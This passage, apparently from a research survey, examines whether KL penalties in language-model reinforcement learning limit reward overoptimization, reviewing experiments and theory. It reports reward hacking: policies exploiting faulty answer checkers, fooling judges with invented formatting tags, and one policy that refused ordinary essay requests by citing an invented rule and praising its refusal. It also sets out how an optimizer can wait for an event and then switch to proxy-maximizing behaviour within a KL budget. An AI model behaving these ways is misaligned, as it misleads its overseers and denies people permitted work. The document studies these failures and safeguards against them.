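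*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the KL penalty by training a seven-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the reward, with one in the loss, and with neither. The version with neither had the highest average score on three benchmarks, and its responses grew longest. The KL terms slowed training and used computation that the developers preferred to spend on raising the reward.

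Other teams disagreed about whether the penalty was harmful. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo left it out, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large improvements. The Skywork-OR1 team found that the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence was nearly zero and its test scores stopped rising. A smaller coefficient might have prevented this.

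A correct final answer is still a proxy for sound reasoning, and a program that checks answers can have errors, so Hu and colleagues overstate their case when they say that their simple reward leaves no room for reward hacking. A KL penalty would be unusually effective against some of those errors. Suppose 4.9% of the reference policy's answers are correct and another 0.1% pass by exploiting a flaw in the checker. Both kinds get the same reward, so at any positive β the tilted policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The exploit never exceeds 2% of answers, and the divergence never exceeds ln 20, or 3.0 nats. As β approaches zero, the tilted policy becomes a quantilizer that samples from the passing 5%.

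This protection disappears when β is exactly 0. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then no longer depends on the starting model. A policy that always exploits the flaw gets the same maximum reward as one that always solves the problem. Whether training finds one or the other depends on the algorithm and the starting point.

The methods that remain in these systems limit individual updates. PPO and GRPO normally stop rewarding increases in a token's probability once that probability is 20% higher than when the model wrote the batch. At 20% per batch, a token's probability can still rise from 1% to near certainty in about 25 batches. *DAPO* raises the limit to 28% to help rare tokens become common, but a limit on overoptimization would be meant to slow that kind of change.

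Reports from 2026 describe more models trained without the penalty. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement and that the training recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference policy. For TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0.

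Their main concern was that the model being trained can differ considerably from the copy that generates its training data when tasks are long or updates are delayed. TMax was stable below five turns but became less stable beyond ten. New methods therefore ignore tokens to which the two models assign probabilities that are too different. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference can also help. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that training on outdated samples failed without the penalty but was stable with a coefficient of 0.005.

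Training on a model's own answers may also keep it fairly close to its starting point, even without a KL penalty. Lambert describes research in which reinforcement learning found solutions with a lower KL divergence from the starting model than training on fixed examples did, and the models forgot less of what they knew. But this tendency doesn't stop a policy from moving far if the reward keeps rising.

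The penalty remains common where the reward comes from human preferences, but some researchers want to replace it there too. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* changes the reward to account for possible errors in it and uses KL only to track how far the policy has moved. The paper argues that staying near a reference policy also suppresses useful improvement.

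### Training cost and thinking cost

A boundedly rational agent incurs an information cost for deliberating on every decision, but the KL penalty applies only during training. When the trained model uses ten times as many tokens on a problem, the user pays for the extra computation, but the model incurs no KL penalty.

The length penalty in *DAPO* comes closer to penalizing deliberation. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens have no penalty. Beyond that length the reward falls steadily, by 0.5 at 18,432 tokens and by 1 at 20,480. *DAPO* introduced the penalty to handle responses that ran past the maximum length. It depends only on the number of tokens, so a short response can still exploit the checker without incurring it. This penalty also ends with training, although the model may continue to keep its responses within the limit.

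Developers can also use best-of-n sampling to optimize further after training. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares this with reinforcement learning for models that generate images. When the reward is 0 or 1, the penalized optimum can make an image at most exp(1/β) times as likely as before, while best-of-n can make it at most n times as likely. The two limits are equal at β = 1/ln n, which is 0.36 for sixteen samples.

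Training has to reach that limit only once, whereas best-of-16 takes sixteen draws for every request. A developer can also apply best-of-16 to a model trained to its optimum at β = 0.36, which can make some outputs 256 times as likely as under the original reference policy. Selection can add as much as 1.8 nats of divergence from the trained model, and the training penalty does not count this divergence.

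## Experiments on reward overoptimization

Developers can't observe the true reward during ordinary training, so they can't tell whether a KL penalty is preventing overoptimization. Experimenters get around this by using a stronger model's judgments in place of the true reward. They train a weaker reward model to imitate the stronger one, optimize a policy against the weaker model, and score the results with the stronger one. Gao and colleagues used this design in 2022, and several later studies copied it.

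### A gold reward model in place of people

The "gold" model, which stood in for the true reward, was OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained the proxies on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. PPO had no KL penalty except in one experiment.

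They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d·(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(a − b·ln d)

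The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how soon the errors offset this gain.

Setting the derivative of the best-of-n gold score, a − 2b·d, to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b), where the KL divergence is a²/(4b²) and the gold score is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b), the peak's position, as the peak score.) With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. Ten samples would give a score of 0.83, and 60,000 would bring it back down to 0.66.

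For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b − b·ln d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. The peak's position is very sensitive to b. If a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79. A KL limit that suits one reward model could therefore be much too tight or too loose for another.

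Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula from smaller to larger divergences, but they had not chosen that formula in advance. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

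If gold scores are sub-Gaussian, neither formula can hold at every divergence. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it exceeds the √K ceiling near that point. Alternatives with a finite slope there extrapolated worse or needed another constant. At large divergences, the best-of-n formula predicts losses that grow in proportion to the divergence, which is faster than the same ceiling allows.

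Larger reward models and more preference data both gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every size of reward model, so only b had to change. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to extremal errors, and the difference between a and the slope of the proxy score to regressional errors. On this reading, enlarging the reward model mainly reduces its errors on unfamiliar answers.

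The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. The paper shows which answers best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" when the proxy had 12 million parameters:

| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
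| 30 | Something used to stir liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model itself scores the pothole above the sponge. It is only a better proxy, so these experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model and miss any errors the two models share.

### A penalty that acts like early stopping

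In the experiment with KL penalties, the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. Plotted against the policy's distance from its starting point, the gold score followed the same curve whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on that curve, much like stopping an unpenalized run at that point.

The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence, as the theory predicts. But the gold score at that divergence did not measurably improve, so essentially all of the additional proxy reward was error. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

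The KL penalty did not improve the best attainable policy, but a KL limit can still work as a cap here. If the penalty makes training settle near the peak, it prevents the later decline. The limit doesn't have to be exact. According to the fitted formula for reinforcement learning, stopping at half the peak's KL divergence gives up about 5% of the gain, and stopping at twice the peak's divergence gives up about 8%.

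Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. They mostly used PPO's defaults and judged the effect from overlapping curves in a plot. PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of the KL divergence from the starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

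### KL divergence as a gauge of pressure

Within each method, KL divergence was a good measure of how far optimization had gone. It gave smooth curves and predicted where the gold score would peak for policies of different sizes. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

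KL was not comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to reach the peak and to pass it. Ten nats may therefore be well past the peak for best-of-n but short of it for reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the scores at first, but it peaked at a higher gold score. The proxy score seems better for comparing methods, although finding the peak still requires the gold score.

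### Training directly on preferences

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but they overoptimize too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions, and tried seven values of β for each method. They used GPT-4 to measure how often the trained model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

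For all three methods, the win rate generally rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Models with looser limits often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and got worse as training continued and the divergence increased. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall therefore seems more reliable than either formula.

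β was a poor guide to how far a model would move. With the same β, the smallest model diverged much further than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO generally diverged less than DPO, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

Rafailov and colleagues give a reason why β can fail to keep the policy close to the reference. Suppose the data contain one comparison in which answer y₁ is preferred to y₂ and another in which y₂ is preferred to y₁. The loss depends only on the relative probability of these two answers, so it is equally low when the policy splits its probability between them and when it gives nearly all its probability to a third answer that nobody compared. If that third answer had a reference probability of 0.001, making it certain would move the policy 6.9 nats of KL divergence from the reference without increasing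 the loss.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length predicted the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. Length predicted more of the change in smaller models and in models with smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features of its data. If so, a tight KL limit could leave a simple exploit in place while preventing improvements that are harder to learn. A length penalty changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop overoptimization.

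### Language models as judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used those models as judges in GRPO training for up to 1,200 steps.

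When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end.

To test whether a KL penalty would reduce reward hacking, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest non-reasoning judge (14 billion parameters) with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight, which they note agrees with the 2022 result.

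The experiment shows that a KL penalty at commonly used weights can fail to limit overoptimization. It is weaker evidence about strict limits, because even a weight of 0.1 may have constrained the policy only loosely. If the standard deviation by which GRPO divides the scores is one point, a four-point advantage multiplies the odds of an answer by e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, under the tilted policy at β = 0.1. A much larger weight might have prevented the hacking, but perhaps also most of the learning.

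Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also got high scores from the gold judge, with a rapid rise after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's answers, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge too. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, invented a rule that prohibited such essays, and added a note praising its refusal. It used this strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected.

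The same policy won about 90% of comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, placing it just behind OpenAI's o3. In a case like this, a developer waiting for the gold score to peak would keep training, because the score never falls. These runs had no KL penalty. A penalty might have worked better against this exploit than against the earlier ones, since the starting model would almost never refuse an ordinary essay request by citing an invented rule, but the study did not test this.

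### Resets and gradient regularization

The 2022 experiment suggests that a policy's gold score can be calculated from its KL divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports an exception. It trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using an open 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. In some runs, it reset the reference policy to the current policy at regular intervals. For Pythia 1B, these runs reached higher gold scores than runs with any fixed β at the same KL divergence from the original model.

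The gold model compared the trained models' summaries with reference summaries, giving these win rates:

| Model | Before training | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, such resets only lower the effective β, but the paper attributes their advantage to the way training proceeds. Late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. Resets also require many more training steps, so some of the gain may come from policies that are closer to their optimum.

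Gao and colleagues had also predicted a benefit from repeated rounds, but they considered rounds that each use fresh feedback and a newly trained reward model. If a and b stay the same across rounds and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·ln k. The peak score also becomes k times as high and occurs k times as far out. They expected this prediction to fail for large k. Their argument does not explain why the resets improved results, because the resets kept the same reward model.

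The paper's explanation concerns sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where nearly identical answers get very different scores. At least one of those scores is probably wrong, because the answers should be similar in quality. The paper therefore penalizes the squared size of the gradient, which steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when the network's parameters change. The argument assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but language models choose among discrete tokens. The penalty also does not help where the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region.

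The next table compares this gradient penalty with a KL penalty on models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates on general instructions, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The GSM8K figures are the percentages of school mathematics problems answered correctly.

| Training reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
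| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, language model judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, language model judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K, rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based check, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

This study gives the best evidence here that a KL penalty can limit overoptimization. When a language model judged the mathematics answers, the smaller model, trained without a penalty, learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty but rose to 55.5% with one. When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty did not help, and it made the smaller model worse.

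The 1.9% figure overstates the penalty's advantage over early stopping because it comes from the end of training. In the run the paper plots, for the smaller model, accuracy without a penalty peaked early and then declined. The AlpacaFarm experiments used early stopping in every run, and the KL penalty still raised the largest model's win rate by 8.6 points. The stopping rule relied on the win rate during training, so it may have missed the best point to stop, but the result still suggests that the penalty can sometimes do more than early stopping.

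### Checkers that accept wrong answers

When an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers, the tilted policy keeps the original ratio of correct answers to accepted errors at every positive β. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether training does the same. They trained a tiny transformer with 101,706 parameters on single-digit multiplication. The task had only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly.

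For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts had the same accepted wrong answer. Before training with the checker, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers on an average prompt. When each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty reduced this share to 2.5%. When all prompts had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. Tripling the learning rate raised it to about 73%.

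This happens because all the prompts use the same network. If the checker accepts 17 for one problem but rejects it for the other 63, training on those 63 makes the network less likely to answer 17 to any problem. If the checker accepts 17 for every problem, training on each one makes that answer more likely. The dependence disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network. At high learning rates, however, training increased even the errors that the checker accepted for only one prompt.

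A KL penalty removes this effect, whether it is harmful or helpful. In the case where each prompt had its own accepted error, raising β from 0 to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting value, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. A smaller positive β could not fully recover the lost accuracy. As β approaches zero, the tilted policy gives only accepted answers, but 12.8% of these are still wrong, which limits accuracy to about 0.87. The unpenalized run did better because it did not follow the theory's optimum.

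The penalty would help where training makes the errors more common, as with the shared error at the higher learning rate. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the starting model's mix of correct and wrong answers is better than the mix training would reach without it. Their model is very small, and they planted the errors themselves, so the sizes of these effects may differ in language models.

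*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a more general argument. A KL penalty limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. If training starts at the reference policy and the checker accepts a fraction p₀ of that policy's answers, the divergence under idealized training can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β. By the √K ceiling, the probability of accepted errors can then change by at most √((1 − p₀)/(2β)).

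This guarantee is weak at ordinary values of β. If p₀ is 0.6, β = 0.1 allows up to 4 nats, and the resulting limit on the change is above 100 percentage points, so it excludes nothing. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points would require β = 20. At that value, the tilted policy would raise the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one by only 5%, so the model would learn almost nothing.

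Moya and colleagues also prove that a method that uses only the checker's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing correct answers. For any set of verdicts, swapping which accepted answers are correct and which are errors would leave the training record unchanged, so an update that reduced the errors in one case would reduce the correct answers in the other. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference is subject to this limit because it contains no information about which accepted answers are correct.

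The researchers tested a remedy on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The researchers first trained the model on 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the checker accepted, and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

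Moya and colleagues audited some of the accepted answers and used the results to push the policy away from the errors they found, without slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. If the starting model reproduced its training mixture on every prompt, an exact KL penalty would have kept correct answers and accepted errors equally common. At most half of the answers would then have been correct, which is still far better than the result of unpenalized GRPO.

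## What the reference policy has to be

KL budgets, quantilizer ceilings and chi-squared penalties all restrict how far a policy can move from the reference policy π₀, but none restricts what π₀ itself does. The safety argument for the KL penalty therefore depends on the premise that π₀ behaves acceptably. Demski and Garrabrant question the same premise in quantilization, asking where a "trusted" distribution comes from and how a designer could estimate its average error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

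The reference could be a person whose conduct the developers trust, a model that imitates such people, or a model that earlier training has optimized.

### People, imitations and optimized models

A trusted person is the best reference in principle, and the trust can be narrow, since Cohen and colleagues require only that the demonstrator avoids the particular outcomes the developers fear. People can supply samples, so a developer could apply best-of-n to human answers directly. But a KL penalty needs the reference probability of every answer the policy writes, and nobody can calculate the probability that a person would write a given paragraph, so the developer needs a model of the person.

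Language model developers get one by training a network to predict human text, and they usually train it further before using it as the reference. If that further training exploited a faulty reward, the next penalty protects the exploit. In Gans's three-answer example, training at β = 0.005 produces a policy that gives the hack 69% of the time and the best answer 31% of the time. Suppose the developers then correct the reward completely, so that it equals the true reward, and train again. The result depends on the reference:

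| Reference for the second training | Hack at β = 0.1 | Hack at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| Policy that learned the hack | 1.5% | 57% |

The stronger penalty preserves more of the earlier fault.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model through four rounds, with new preference data and a new reward model in each. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was robust. Runs that started from later policies often failed to recover from early overoptimization. The starting point and the reference policy changed together in these runs, and the penalty weight β was only 0.0001, so the failures probably had more to do with the starting point than with the penalty.

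A reference can also do harm if it lacks useful behaviours. Developers often distil a large model, training a smaller one to imitate it, and then use the smaller model as the reference. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that distillation removes rare behaviours, including good ones, and that the penalty then discourages the policy from recovering them. They tested this on artificial data with eight clusters, where the larger model covered six and the distilled model three or four, and on the SmolLM2 family of language models. In both settings, training on preferences before distillation gave better results than training on them afterwards.

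They describe the penalty on a lost behaviour as infinite, which is true only if its reference probability is exactly zero. At β = 0.1, making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain reduces the training objective by 1.4 units of reward, which a strong preference could outweigh. What they call the sampling trap is probably the more serious obstacle. A policy near the reference produces the behaviour about once in a million answers, so there is almost never an instance for training to reward.

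### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Let τ be the trusted person's policy and π₀ the imitation of it. The definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ τ) = KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ π(a)·ln( π₀(a)/τ(a) )

The penalty controls only the first term on the right. The second term measures how much the imitator overrates the new policy's actions, and an optimizer can increase it by favouring the actions that the imitator overrates most.

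Cohen and colleagues show how large the gap can be. Suppose a person never takes some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence KL(τ ‖ π₀) is then 0.01 nats. Training on human text reduces the divergence in this direction, so by that measure the imitation is nearly perfect. But a policy that copies the imitator has an infinite divergence from the person, and a policy allowed a KL divergence of 1 nat from the imitator could take the action 36% of the time. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be far from the person even when it is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to the person.

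If the trusted policy is a model, developers can train the imitator on the other direction, KL(π₀ ‖ τ), which strongly penalizes the imitator for doing things the trusted policy never does. This training requires the trusted policy's probabilities, which a person couldn't report. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove how much data it takes in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*. Even with this training, the second term can be large, because the imitator may give an action it rarely takes an enormous multiple of the probability the trusted policy gives it.

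Some of their results assume that no student makes any sequence of events more than e^B times as likely as the teacher does. Under that assumption, the second term is at most B, and a policy within K nats of the student is within K + B nats of the teacher. The safety argument therefore requires a limit on the ratio of the imitator's probability to the teacher's for every action, which a good average prediction score does not guarantee.

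### How an optimizer uses an open-minded imitator

Cohen and colleagues test whether a sufficiently good imitator would avoid overrating anything important. They use an idealized imitator, Solomonoff induction, which assigns a prior weight of 2⁻ˡ to every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator chooses actions, where l is the length of the hypothesis's program in bits. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the demonstrator acts, and predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

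The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted the demonstrator well. Build a second one that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, and from then on predicts a policy that gets nearly the maximum proxy reward.
2. The second program is longer by only the number of bits needed to describe E, the proxy reward and a search for the high-reward policy. Call this number Δ. Its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
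3. If E has never happened, the two hypotheses have made identical predictions, so no amount of past data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. The same holds for every hypothesis. When E first happens, the imitator therefore gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight to the prediction that the demonstrator will now maximize the proxy reward.

An optimizer can adopt that policy at a cost of at most Δ·ln 2 nats. Let L(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, v any proxy value below the best attainable, and P(h) the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. Theorem 1 states that some policy π has an expected proxy reward above v and

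KL(π ‖ π₀) < [ d + L(U) + L(E) + L(v·P(h)) ] · ln 2

Here d is a constant for the search code, and the last length is the information needed to specify when the search stops. (The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that also holds.) The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent acts after E, or on how the demonstrator behaved before it. An agent can copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, which uses none of its budget, and then use the whole budget.

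More training data barely helps. It affects only L(E). With more data, the simplest events have already happened, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Their proof uses the event "it is now step T", which is always new when it arrives. Some very large numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have short descriptions, so there is always a future step with a short description. That step may lie far beyond the life of any real agent, but Cohen and colleagues also point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

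The bound may be large. If the description takes 100 bits, the switch takes up to 69 nats, and a budget of 10 nats lets the agent switch about 15% of the time. At 1,000 bits, this falls to about 1.5%. A search procedure and Bayes' rule would probably take at least 1,000 bits of code in an ordinary programming language. A strict budget over the agent's whole life could therefore still provide some protection, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. More worryingly, better imitation hardly makes a looser budget any safer.

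### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the reference policy for the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

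They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a policy network that tracks the budget left in the episode and mixes its own choices with Mixtral's to stay within it. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

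The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty line from the student, which the classifier scores as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more exchanges, and so more rewards, into the episode. The 10-nat agents could not make that change within their limit and kept the conversation silent only part of the time.

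GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent with the larger budget, counting the base model as having none:

| Question | 20 nats v. base model | 10 nats v. base model | 20 nats v. 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 11.3% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 4.0% | 29.0% | 14.3% |

The agents used most of their divergence budget in the first few replies. After several silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost no divergence, and longer episodes make the drift worse. When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, empty replies remained about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. At 20 nats, the average divergence fell from 0.08 to 0.04 nats per token, but a larger share of the conversation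 came after the switch to silence. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

They argue that the agents had moved further from people than from Mixtral. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they consider whether even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would have a teacher who keeps silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you." They doubt it. If they are right, a teacher who is always silent is more than 10 nats from human behaviour. This argument rests on a guess about human conversations, and it fits the 10-nat agents poorly because they were not always silent.

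The experiment also can't separate the effect of a bad imitation from the effect of a large budget. Even if the imitation of people were perfect, 20 nats would be enough to make any behavior certain if people show it in more than two of every billion conversations.

Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian reasoner, and that both it and the training method are too weak to directly show the failure the theorem describes. They add that silence is simple, but not because it maximizes the reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that high-reward policies tend to have short descriptions. They consider the other parts of the argument confirmed, namely that an imitator leaves some probability on simple behaviour that people would not show, and that an optimizer finds and amplifies it.

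### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, they propose a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It also keeps many hypotheses about the demonstrator, but it gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis in a top set of the most credible ones, instead of averaging them. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses that are at least as credible, itself included. (This α is a threshold, unrelated to the inverse temperature.) When the hypotheses in the top set disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

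If the top set contains the truth, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The second term in the formula for KL(π ‖ τ) then can't be positive, so

KL(π ‖ τ) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Any policy within K nats of this imitator is also within K nats of the person. An action the person never takes also has probability zero under the imitator, so no finite budget permits it. The condition holds at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

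Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the imitator on a toy problem about a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. At one point, credible hypotheses put the probability of one recommendation between 11% and 44%, and the imitator used 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

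Requests also provably become rarer over time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. In the toy problem, with equal prior weights, this bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for estimating when requests will become rare.

The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many real settings. It also requires α to be well below w, which nobody knows. The imitator is also intractable, so they could not test it as a reference policy. They suggest that several trained models might approximate the top set, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on this without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

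*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that also has to earn a high reward. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero, provided that it can transfer what it learns between similar situations. If ten numbers describe a situation, however, halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

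*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related but more practical method, which combines k models, at least s of them safe, without knowing which ones are safe. The method draws an answer from a random model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give that answer, divided by the average of all k. After rejecting R answers, it gives none. Suppose two of three models give an answer a probability of 0.1% and the third, which an attacker has altered, gives it 20%. With s = 2, the method accepts that answer only about 1.5% of the times it is drawn. The overall chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

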